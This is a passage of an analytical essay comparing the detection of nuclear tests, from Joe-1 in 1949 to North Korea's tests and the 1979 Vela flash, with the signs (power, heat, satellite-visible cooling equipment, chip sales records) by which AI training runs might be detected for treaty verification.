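Hillenkoetter told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on 17 October that the estimate had been wrong by "a few months" and that he did not think the United States had been taken by surprise. That figure is defensible only if the error is measured from mid-1950, a date he had described to Truman as remotely possible, and even then the error was ten months. Senator Brien McMahon, the committee's chairman, read out the estimate, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Senator Eugene Millikin called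 it a "very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chester Holifield defended Hillenkoetter, saying that nobody could order intelligence out of Russia like groceries.

Senator Edwin Johnson questioned whether the Soviet Union could have found the best way to build a bomb without help. Hillenkoetter answered that Soviet scientists were very good. They were, but Fuchs's arrest a few months later showed that Johnson had reason to doubt that they had worked alone.

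Historians also disagree about how bad the failure was. Houghton argues that the effort against the Soviet Union failed in every respect: in collecting information, analysing it and getting the results to policymakers. He blames a vicious circle in which poor intelligence led to forecasts of a distant bomb, and those forecasts removed the urgency of improving the intelligence. The circle is plausible, but "every respect" goes too far, because collection at Bitterfeld was excellent. Collection inside the Soviet Union was dismal, and Lowenhaupt recalls only one further informant on Elektrostal before mid-1950.

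Steury blames a general failure to combine the available evidence. He adds that none of the roughly 80 estimates the Office of Reports and Estimates wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt solely with the Soviet bomb. That count exaggerates the neglect, because the CIA also issued separate reports on the subject, including those of July 1948 and August 1949. He is more convincing about the analysts. Most were scientists used to hard data, and a table of ore reserves seemed more solid to them than a story from a chemical engineer in Berlin, even though the table rested on old surveys of a country that nobody in the West could inspect and the engineer's story had passed every check.

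### Why Truman spoke when he did

The Atomic Energy Commission wanted a quick announcement. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history, the commissioners worried from mid-September that the news would leak. On 19 September they sent a general by military aircraft to fetch their chairman, David Lilienthal, from his holiday on Martha's Vineyard, and the next afternoon he put the case to Truman. Truman wanted to wait because Britain had just devalued the pound, strikes threatened at home and the United Nations General Assembly was meeting in New York. He was also not certain that the Russians had a bomb.

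The State Department had already started drafting answers to the questions an announcement would raise. Carlton Savage, one of the officials drafting them, recorded that word came on 21 September that Truman was not ready. Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, both advised waiting. Truman's press secretary told Savage that the American people had had "about all the bad news they could stand". But that day Truman reviewed the evidence with the Joint Chiefs of Staff and invited McMahon to the White House. At nine o'clock on Friday 23 September, the State Department learned that he would make the announcement at eleven.

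History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019) explains the timing of Truman's announcement as an attempt to forestall Soviet boasting. Hewlett and Duncan's explanation, fear of a leak, is better supported, because that fear came up repeatedly in the Commission's discussions that month. The two motives are compatible. Either a leak or a Soviet boast would have deprived Truman of the chance to present the news calmly.

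Truman presented the news very calmly. He left out the date, place and method, and he spoke of an explosion rather than a weapon, which may have been because he still had doubts. He spent most of his statement reminding people that other countries had been bound to catch up and that the United States wanted international control of atomic energy. Acheson said the same day that the event "makes no change in our policy", in remarks that appear with Truman's statement.

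Members of the Joint Committee heard the news that morning from Defense Department officials, who would not discuss how they knew. Some members talked vaguely of military reprisals. When a storm broke over the Capitol, somebody said the thunder must be "Number Two", and the laughter eased the tension. The newspapers were calm. They reported that the bomb had come about two years earlier than intelligence had predicted, but the actual gap was about four years.

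### Moscow's reply

TASS's claim that the Soviet Union had possessed the secret since 1947 referred to a speech by Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov in November of that year. After the speech, Time's *Atomic Age to Shake in Our Shoes* pointed out that American scientists had been saying for two years that the bomb had no basic secret left. Knowing the secret was far short of having a bomb, and by treating them as the same, TASS could deny that anything new had happened.

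Washington officials did not believe it. In press reports collected by Papers Past, they argued that the Soviet Union could hardly have a bomb without testing it, and that the United States would almost certainly have known of an earlier test. The first argument was good, but the second was mostly bluff, because the United States had no detection system in 1947.

Burr does not name the spies at the British Embassy who told Moscow about the method, but Kim Philby, the British secret service's liaison with the CIA, was a Soviet agent and is an obvious suspect. Knowing about the filters did not help the Soviet Union hide its next open-air test two years later.

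### Production, the hydrogen bomb and NSC 68

The detection first boosted existing plans to expand American bomb production. A committee under Johnson, Acheson and Lilienthal had been drafting a proposal for the expansion before most of its staff had heard of the debris. On 28 September Lilienthal told the Joint Committee that the expansion would need up to $350 million for a uranium plant and $30 million for a reactor's waterworks. Truman declined to ask for the money at once, partly because a last-minute request would make the government look alarmed.

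On 30 September, Lewis Strauss drafted a memorandum to his fellow Commissioners arguing that the United States had lost its absolute superiority a week earlier and could regain it only by a "quantum jump". He meant the hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion would set off the fusion of light nuclei and release far more energy. Scientists at Los Alamos had studied the idea for years without finding a workable design. When Strauss raised it with Admiral Sidney Souers, the secretary of the National Security Council, Souers found that Truman seemed to know nothing about it. Truman asked Souers to bring him the question quickly.

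The Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez reached Washington on 8 October, also to lobby for a hydrogen bomb. They feared that the Soviet Union would try to overtake the United States by going straight for one. At the end of the month the Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme, according to PBS's chronology. Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* (2009) says that the Soviet test gave the project its "major impetus". That seems right about the politics, since Strauss, Lawrence and Alvarez all presented the weapon as an answer to the test, but the test did not help solve the design problem.

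The debris also did not show how many bombs the Soviet Union had. After underestimating the Soviet Union for three years, American officials now overestimated it. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that Soviet aircraft could bomb the north-western United States and return. According to Burr, the Soviet Union still had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951. A CIA estimate of April 1950 suggested, very tentatively, that about 200 bombs on the right targets might decide a war.

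That same month American officials completed NSC 68, a paper calling for a huge increase in military spending. Burr counts the Soviet bomb among the paper's causes, and notes that Stalin had hoped to avoid this reaction by keeping quiet. He also follows the historian Evgueni Bajanov in arguing that the bomb made Stalin more willing to support a North Korean attack on the South. The bomb's effect on Stalin did not depend on its detection by American aircraft, because he knew he had it whether or not Washington did. Truman held back from the spending NSC 68 called for until North Korea attacked in June 1950.

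## Nuclear explosions that left no usable debris

About three-quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place underground, and the filters used in 1949 would have caught little or no debris from them. An underground bomb produces the same fission products as one on a tower, but it also vaporises and melts the surrounding rock. The molten rock runs to the bottom of the cavity and hardens into glass, which traps most of the plutonium and metals such as zirconium and cerium. The debris therefore meets four of the five conditions for an unavoidable signature, but not the requirement that it leave the site.

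Gases are harder to contain than solid debris. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, and Discover's *The Mystery of the Missing Xenon* explains that it can filter out through fissures in the rock. The most useful isotope, xenon-133, has a half-life of just over five days, so about 16 per cent is left after two weeks. Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon-133, so analysts need wind records or a second isotope to link a detection to an explosion.

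### North Korea in 2006 and 2009

North Korea exploded its first nuclear bomb underground on 9 October 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s 2009 Nuclear Test* quotes an American intelligence statement that air samples taken two days later contained radioactive debris. Officials would not say whether the debris was gas or particles. Particles could have carried plutonium from the core. If analysts had only xenon, they would have had to infer the fuel from small differences in isotope proportions. American officials did tell reporters that the bomb used plutonium.

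Swedish defence scientists flew equipment to South Korea, began sampling within three days of the test and found radioactive xenon in every sample. After two weeks the gas reached a monitoring station at Yellowknife, in northern Canada. A medical-isotope plant in Ontario was releasing xenon-133 at the time, so linking the gas to Korea depended on tracing the winds backwards, much as the Weather Bureau had done in 1949.

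North Korea announced a second test on 25 May 2009. The table compares the two tests, using the American yield estimates and figures from the CTBTO's *2009 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2009) and *Experts sure about nature of the DPRK event*. The CTBTO, based in Vienna, runs the monitoring network for a 1996 treaty that would ban all nuclear explosions but has never come into force.

| | October 2006 | May 2009 |
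|---|---|---|
| Seismic magnitude | 4.1 | 4.52 |
| Seismic stations that registered it | 22 | 61 |
| Estimated yield | Under 1 kiloton | A few kilotons |
| Stations able to detect xenon | 10 | 22 |
| Xenon | Found up to 7,500 km away | None reported |

The second explosion was larger, and by then the network had more than twice as many xenon stations, some nearby in China, Japan and Russia. Even so, no station detected xenon that analysts could attribute to the test.

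The Congressional Research Service report includes an estimate that North Korea contained over 99.9 per cent of the radioactive material. A rough calculation suggests that the rest could have been too dilute to detect. Five days after a four-kiloton explosion, its xenon-133 produces about 3 × 10¹⁶ decays per second. If a thousandth of the xenon leaked and spread through the block of air used earlier for Joe-1, each cubic metre would produce about 0.0006 decays per second. The CTBTO expects its stations to detect 0.001, and Joe-1's debris would have produced 34. Stations near the site would normally encounter more concentrated xenon, so North Korea may also have been lucky with the wind.

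Some analysts wondered whether the second explosion was nuclear, since a large chemical explosion shakes the ground in much the same way. Geoffrey Forden of MIT calculated that about four ten-ton truckloads a day could fill a chamber with 2,500 tons of TNT in two months, possibly without the West noticing. Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia University, thought this highly implausible, because several thousand tons of explosives would have had to go off at the same instant and the preparations would have attracted attention. Richards has the better case, since North Korea had already exploded a real bomb and had little reason to take such trouble to fake one. Still, American intelligence said only that the explosion was "probably" nuclear.

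After containing one test, North Korea apparently failed to contain its next, the third, in February 2013. About eight weeks later, a station at Takasaki in Japan detected two xenon isotopes in a ratio that the CTBTO (2013) considered consistent with the test. By then, less than a thousandth of the original xenon-133 was left.

In 2009, seismic waves allowed the CTBTO to narrow the source within hours to an area of 860 square kilometres, about the size of Berlin. Inspectors on the ground could have looked for the radioactive cavity, but without a treaty in force they would have needed North Korea's permission. The Congressional Research Service adds that a country could let an ally test a bomb on its territory. Seismographs would register the explosion, but without debris, nobody could tell from technical evidence whose bomb it was.

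### A flash over the southern ocean

A nuclear bomb exploded in the open air flashes twice. The fireball shines at first, then its shock wave heats the surrounding air until that air becomes opaque and hides the hotter interior. As the shocked air cools and clears, the interior shines through again for longer. In 1963 the United States began launching satellites called Vela to watch for nuclear tests, and later models carried two light sensors to record this double flash.

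On 22 September 1979 the ten-year-old satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash from somewhere in a region 3,000 miles across that included parts of the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean, southern Africa and Antarctica. According to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006), Vela satellites had recorded 41 double flashes before, and every one had proved to be a nuclear explosion. The satellite's two sensors differed in sensitivity, but the ratio between their readings should have been the same as in earlier explosions, and for the second flash of the pair it was not.

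AFOAT-1's successor, the Air Force Technical Applications Center, sent aircraft to collect debris. The CIA had people in nearby countries pick leaves off trees to check for fallout. Neither effort seems to have found anything. Burr and Cohen (2016), in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*, add that a report of fission products in New Zealand rainwater was a false alarm.

But the search was poor. The aircraft took several days to get there. *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, by Cohen and Burr, describes a 2019 meeting of former officials and scientists at which John Deutch, the under-secretary of energy at the time of the search, called this delay "chillingly bad". An account on the Nuclear Weapon Archive website says the flights never entered the low-pressure air mass that had been over the site. In 1949, by contrast, patrols were crossing the debris's path before anyone suspected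 a test.

### The White House panel

Frank Press, President Jimmy Carter's science adviser, asked eight scientists under Jack Ruina of MIT to review the evidence. In January 1980, Press wrote in a memorandum, *South Atlantic Event*, that the panel could not tell whether the flash was nuclear, and that the lack of corroborating evidence had weighed heavily in its thinking. The panel finished its report in May. *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion* (Press, 1980) summarised its conclusion that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion", though the panel could not rule one out. The panel thought a small meteoroid might have hit the satellite and knocked loose fragments that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

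One member told the magazine *Science* that the panel began with odds of four to one in favour of an explosion and ended at four to one against. The missing debris could justify that 16-fold drop alone only if the search had about a 94 per cent chance of finding debris from a real test. The aircraft arrived days late over a vast ocean and had a much lower chance than that, so most of the shift should have come from the satellite data.

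Those data are still in dispute. Richard Muller, a member of the panel, said in 2019 that false signals with two humps were common and that the chance of a nuclear explosion was about zero. Lars-Erik De Geer, a retired Swedish defence scientist, replied that the Vela satellites had recorded at most about a hundred unexplained signals and that none was a true double pulse. He and Christopher Wright had argued in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017) that a meteoroid was much less likely than the panel had assumed, because most of the fragments would have flown out of the sensors' view. Their argument weakens the meteoroid theory more than the panel's verdict, since the panel never insisted on that cause.

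Several former officials suspect that politics influenced the panel. Israel, possibly with South African help, was a leading suspect, and Carter had brokered its peace treaty with Egypt only six months before. Muller and another member, Richard Garwin, firmly deny any pressure. In *More from a Ruina-panel Member* (2019), Garwin still held the panel's view but said new evidence could change his mind.

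### Iodine in Australian sheep

The nearest thing to debris came from sheep thyroids collected at a slaughterhouse in Melbourne. Lester Van Middlesworth, a professor in Memphis, Tennessee, had for years received thyroids from there to check for iodine-131, a fission product with a half-life of eight days. Sheep swallow it with contaminated grass, and their thyroids concentrate it. De Geer and Wright (2018), in a second article also titled *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, examined his notebooks and argued that three samples from October and November 1979 contained iodine-131 from a nuclear test.

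The weather could have carried fallout to the sheep. American meteorologists calculated that a cloud from the Prince Edward Islands, a South African possession in the southern Indian Ocean, would have crossed south-eastern Australia on 26 September, when about five millimetres of rain fell on sheep pasture there. But the amount of iodine was tiny. De Geer and Wright's estimate for the first sample comes to about four decays a minute per gram of thyroid, compared with hundreds or thousands after French tests in the Pacific. Van Middlesworth measured that sample on 12 November, when only about 1 per cent of any iodine-131 from 22 September would have remained.

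At first he thought there was no iodine. He changed his mind after measuring the same thyroids again in February 1980, when the signal had gone, as it should have if it came from iodine. Harold Beck, of a government radiation laboratory in New York, objected that the signal might have come from decay products of radon, one of which, lead-214, emits gamma rays of almost the same energy as iodine-131. The repeat measurement doesn't fully answer his objection, because the amount of radon in a laboratory's air also changes from day to day.

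They also argued over whether there was a signal at all. Adding up the three samples, De Geer and Wright found about 300 extra counts across four energy channels, each with a background of some 1,100. Random variation grows with the square root of the count, and subtracting one measurement from another doubles the number of counts that contribute to it. The strength of the signal in standard deviations is therefore

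300 ÷ √(2 × 4 × 1,100) ≈ 3.2

Van Middlesworth had claimed a signal of six standard deviations, and Beck had accepted one. In February 1981 they and a Navy scientist agreed on 3.1. Chance alone would produce a signal that strong about once in a thousand measurements, but that figure doesn't account for radon. The samples also showed a second gamma-ray peak where iodine-131 should have one. It was larger than expected, and De Geer and Wright attributed the excess to noise.

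They found no other measurements in the southern hemisphere to confirm the iodine. They argue that Australia's air-monitoring stations could easily have missed such a thin cloud. That is reasonable, but the iodine in the sheep remains the only radioactive evidence.

The Naval Research Laboratory had separate evidence from underwater microphones near Ascension Island, in the South Atlantic, which recorded a pulse 110 minutes after the flash. The laboratory estimated that the sound had travelled about 10,000 kilometres, which takes 111 minutes at 1.5 kilometres a second. The timing fits closely, but the sound came from the south-south-west, while the Prince Edward Islands lie to the south-east. De Geer and Wright attribute this to an echo from an undersea ridge. The laboratory's 300-page report, which Garwin wished the panel had had, was still classified in 2020, so outsiders could not check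 the analysis.

A small nuclear test is the more likely explanation, given the record of the 41 earlier flashes and the timing of the sound, and Burr and Cohen also favour it. If they are right, the test produced debris that nobody collected in time, though some sheep may have taken some in. When one participant at the 2019 meeting asked, nobody in the room knew for certain what had happened.

### Bombs that nobody tested

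A bomb that never explodes produces no fission debris. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945 without first testing the design in a nuclear explosion. The scientists trusted the gun mechanism, and the bomb contained nearly all the uranium-235 they had.

In July 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert, and American intelligence confirmed the find. Under diplomatic pressure, South Africa denied planning a test and cancelled its preparations, but it later built six gun-type uranium bombs without openly testing any. It dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk revealed their existence in 1993.

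Skipping tests limits the weapons a state can build. According to the Congressional Research Service, the simplest bombs are heavy and waste scarce material, and a new nuclear power would need tests to develop small, powerful warheads for long-range missiles. The Soviet Union had a stronger reason to test in 1949, because its plutonium bomb relied on implosion, a far more demanding design.

### The move underground

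In 1949 no country had exploded a nuclear bomb underground. The United States first fully contained such an explosion in 1957, four years before the first Soviet underground test. By then fallout had become a political problem. An American hydrogen bomb had contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, and scientists were finding radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth.

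In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, largely because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections to tell small ones from earthquakes. But it forbade any underground test that spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders, so leaked debris could now be evidence of a treaty violation as well as of a bomb. Another reason to contain the debris was to keep weapon designs secret. France and China did not sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until October 1980.

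The debris from Joe-1 was unavoidable only because the Soviet government chose to test above ground, at a time when it did not know that anyone was monitoring the air for debris. That ignorance does not fully explain the choice, because the Soviet Union kept testing in the atmosphere until December 1962, long after its spies had reported the American detection method.

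## Electricity, heat and buildings as signs of AI training

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots is a list of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it responds to text. Training sets those numbers. Chips run text through the model, compare its guess at each next word with the real word, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat the process with more text. Each step is ordinary arithmetic. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that training a recent leading model takes about 10²⁶ operations. If everyone on Earth did one operation a second, the work would take about 400 million years.

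AI developers use hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings called data centres. Analysts usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, and a chip that works twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

The electricity these chips use and the heat they give off are the obvious traces to test against the five conditions that Joe-1's debris met.

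### As necessary as fission products

A chip does no mechanical work and stores hardly any energy, so practically all the electricity it uses turns into heat. Engineers can reduce the heat per operation but cannot eliminate it, just as a bomb cannot avoid producing fission products. The heat must leave the building, or the closely packed chips would soon overheat. Ostrovsky explains that in a modern data centre, liquid flowing through metal plates absorbs the chips' heat and passes it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors.

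An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the servers, network and cooling adds several hundred more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce treaties on AI, estimates about 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 chips, or 1,000 watts each. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates about 150 MW for 100,000 chips, or 1,500 watts each. At 1,300 watts each, which is between the two estimates, 100,000 chips would draw 130 MW. Each installed chip therefore needs roughly as much electricity as an average American home, which uses about 1,200 watts.

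Some sites are far bigger. The largest in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, according to *AI Data Centers*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The site had computing power equivalent to nearly 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and its computing equipment alone could draw 1,246 MW.

### Ninety gigawatt-hours, quickly or slowly

An H100 can in theory do almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that developers now use for training. It spends much of its time waiting for data, however, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption. The time a training run takes is then

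t = C / (N × r)

where C is the number of operations, N the number of chips and r the useful operations per chip per second. The table applies this to a run of 10²⁶ operations, with 1,300 watts for each chip.

| Chips | Power | Time | Energy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 29 days | 90 gigawatt-hours |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 290 days | 90 gigawatt-hours |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 8 years | 90 gigawatt-hours |

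The useful rate is the least certain number here. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assumes 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, about half the theoretical maximum. At that rate, 100,000 chips would finish in 12 days.

Ninety gigawatt-hours is about three and a half times the energy Joe-1 released. But the bomb had to release its energy almost at once, because fission spread over a month does not explode. Nor could the explosion have been divided among twenty sites. A developer can spread the computation over more time or more sites and still get a trained model.

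Splitting a training run across sites makes it more expensive, because the sites have to keep exchanging results. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a run on 100,000 chips split among 20 data centres, each with 5,000 chips and drawing about 6 MW. They suggest that even if the split made the run 30 per cent more expensive, a government determined to break a treaty could afford it. Google had already trained its Gemini models across several data centres, though these had fast links between them. When they wrote the paper, training at widely separated sites with slow links had worked mainly in small experiments, so their example was a forecast.

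### Warm air does not carry a label

Joe-1's debris crossed the Pacific and was still recognisable. Heat from a data centre fades into the surrounding air within a short distance. Suppose 130 MW of heat enters a stream of air 500 metres wide and 100 metres deep, moving at 5 metres a second. It takes about 1,200 joules to warm a cubic metre of air by one degree Celsius, so the rise in temperature is

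130,000,000 ÷ (500 × 100 × 5 × 1,200) ≈ 0.4 °C

Further downwind, where the stream has spread to 10 kilometres wide and a kilometre deep, the temperature rises by about 0.002 °C. The weather changes it by far more than that from minute to minute.

Wind disperses both fission products and the heat from a data centre, but only the fission products can be collected again, with a filter. Air warmed by a data centre is also no different from air warmed by a sunlit field. Sampling the air far downwind, as weather aircraft did in 1949, would therefore be useless for detecting AI training.

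The observer has to look at the site itself, but a satellite can do this without permission, using daylight images or infrared images that show the heat. This meets the third condition less well than the debris did, because the observer has to know where to point the camera or search a whole country.

### Reading a site from orbit

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units with large fans stand on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside it. A nearby substation connects it to the grid.

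The number and size of the fans also indicate how much power the site can use. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site implied almost exactly the same capacity, but Epoch AI had adjusted its model to fit reference data, so the match is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it seems. Epoch AI expects only about four in five of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates also depend on identifying the equipment correctly. When Epoch AI mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model gave an impossible 1,500 MW.

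Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to follow a site in Inner Mongolia, China. Land clearing began on 8 October 2023. The first building was running by 11 June 2025, when an image showed coloured smears on some of its cooling fans. Many satellite cameras record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a moving fan appears in a slightly different position in each colour. In March 2026 water vapour hung over some of the towers, and in May there were cars outside a second building, whose fans had begun to turn. By August the site had about 170 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

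An observer would have had twenty months' warning between the first bulldozers and the first working building at Horinger. Joe-1's debris gave no such warning, so in this respect a data centre reveals more. But Horinger was never secret. Construction started with an official ceremony, and Epoch AI also drew on company statements and a local government announcement. Finding a secret site would be much harder than following one that was already public.

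The estimates also suggest that Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same computing capacity. Part of the difference may come from Epoch AI's assumption that about a quarter of the racks are empty, but the main reason is probably that Huawei's chips do less work per watt, which makes a site more visible.

### The 10-megawatt limit

Small data centres look much more like other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the cooling equipment of data centres of different sizes with American building statistics. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 MW and usually has large water-cooled equipment with cooling towers, which is economical only above 5 to 10 MW. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower, so several towers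 on such a small building would stand out.

Air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets can cool 1,000 H100-equivalents. An installation of 100 fits entirely in a 12-metre container, with outdoor cooling units of a kind found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten support the limit with a test of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to find data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four sites below that level, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the total sample size, so it is unclear how many sites above 10 MW were tested.

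Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites. A program that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test cannot show where in that range detection begins to fail. The cooling statistics are stronger evidence for a limit near 10 MW, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, especially by intelligence agencies.

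They also do not report how often the program mistook another building for a data centre. If it made this mistake with one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false alarms, nine times as many as AFOAT-1 had before Joe-1.

Data centres that need more than 10 MW usually have visible cooling equipment, but some do not. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips, which probably need well over 10 MW. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as developers pack more power into each building.

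### Other users of the same power

Correctly identifying a data centre does not show that anyone is training an AI model in it. The same chips give off the same heat when they answer users' questions. Ostrovsky puts a typical chatbot answer at around 10¹⁴ operations, so a trillion answers take about as much computation as the training run in the table. Developers also use chips for experiments and for models they never release. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development.

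Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. Most data centres do not specialise in AI, and Scher and Thiergart report that AI accounted for less than a fifth of the industry's power use in 2024. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. The United States government had identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW.

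The pattern of electricity demand might help identify AI training. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a data centre's load as high and flat, with little difference between day and night. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes large, rapid swings at AI sites. Both descriptions can be right if the load is steady from hour to hour but jumps from second to second. Training could plausibly cause such swings, because thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results. The swings might be the closest thing to a distinctive sign of training, but a foreign government would need measurements from the local grid to detect them, which satellite images do not provide.

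Training also produces a characteristic pattern of messages between chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this traffic stays on the site's internal network, where an outsider cannot see it. Only occasional transfers, such as data downloads, use outside networks.

The fifth condition also fails, because a run's heat is gone within hours of the run ending. Chemists could return to Joe-1's debris for further tests, but no laboratory can test last year's heat to work out what the chips were doing. The building may stand for decades, but it is evidence only of the capacity to train a model, not of any particular run.

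### How many chips are on the map

Epoch AI's maps roughly show how much of the world's AI computing an outsider can locate from public evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the mapped sites held 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. That percentage comes from a slightly different count in November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide.

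The figure has since tripled. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that the sites in its database contained 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. In late November the database covered 99 sites, which together could draw 20,400 MW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from news reports, company announcements or other databases, then uses satellite images to confirm and measure it. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. This work is impressive for a private group using mostly public sources, but it does not test whether satellites can find hidden sites. The Air Force's 1948 trial had a similar limitation, because the crews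 knew when and where the bombs would explode.

The other 54 per cent is not necessarily hidden either. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and acknowledges that the many data centres below 100 MW could together be significant. That is ten times the limit suggested by the classifier. Much of the missing capacity is probably in ordinary commercial buildings that nobody has mapped yet.

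The chips' owners are easier to identify. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* draws on manufacturers' revenue, company statements and analysts' estimates. Using these data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips as traceable to a particular company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

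Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest and leave perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but it is very loose, because a million H100s could finish the run in the table in about three days. Epoch AI's count also leaves out chips smuggled into China, which Scher and colleagues estimate at between 100,000 and a million H100s. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be, and the owner may rent it to someone else.

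### Why a very large site would be hard to hide

Scher and colleagues take the opposing view, arguing that a site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually covers a lot of ground, gives off a great deal of heat and has its own substation. One with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city and needs large transmission lines. Even public satellite images show such lines at aluminium smelters and desalination plants. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible too.

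Sales records can show where a missing batch of chips went, even when no image shows the building that houses them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A data centre also needs builders, electricians and technicians, any of whom might tell others about it.

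This case is persuasive for sites with 100,000 chips or more, which have to draw over 100 MW. It is weaker on what a rival can detect without permission. Any country with satellites can see transmission lines, but sales records are in company files. The United States can demand Nvidia's records, while China would have to steal them, and neither can get the other's records of domestically made chips just by asking. Smuggling shows that many chips have already evaded tracking.

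Scher and Thiergart still consider chips a better target than buildings. They argue that smaller sites could matter once developers can train across many of them, and that a government could probably hide any one group of 5,000 chips. They recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, but expect monitoring chips to be more reliable. The two positions differ less than they seem to. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful for finding sites with 10,000 chips or more, only somewhat useful at 1,000 and of no real use at 100.

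### Signs that remain under deliberate concealment

All these estimates become less certain when a government is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They describe the uncertainty as large, and their conclusion rests on argument because nobody has run an open trial in which one team hides a data centre and another looks for it. The evidence most likely to survive concealment comes from people who work on the site and from chips missing from the sales records. Fans and compressors also make noise and shake the ground, but instruments must be nearby to detect this, so they are useful for confirming a suspected site and not for searching a whole country.

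Teague and colleagues examined a hypothetical seabed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 150 to 200 MW. No seabed site close to that size exists. The wind-powered Chinese installation off Shanghai, which is only partly submerged, was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

They found that its heat would rarely show at the surface, because the sea would dilute it to less than the natural variation in temperature. Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 kilometres from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant is about thirty times as powerful and discharges at the surface. The site's transformers would give off a steady hum that an underwater microphone could detect from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometres away. The microphone would usually have to be inside the other country's territorial waters, and ships, wind farms and pumping stations make a similar hum.

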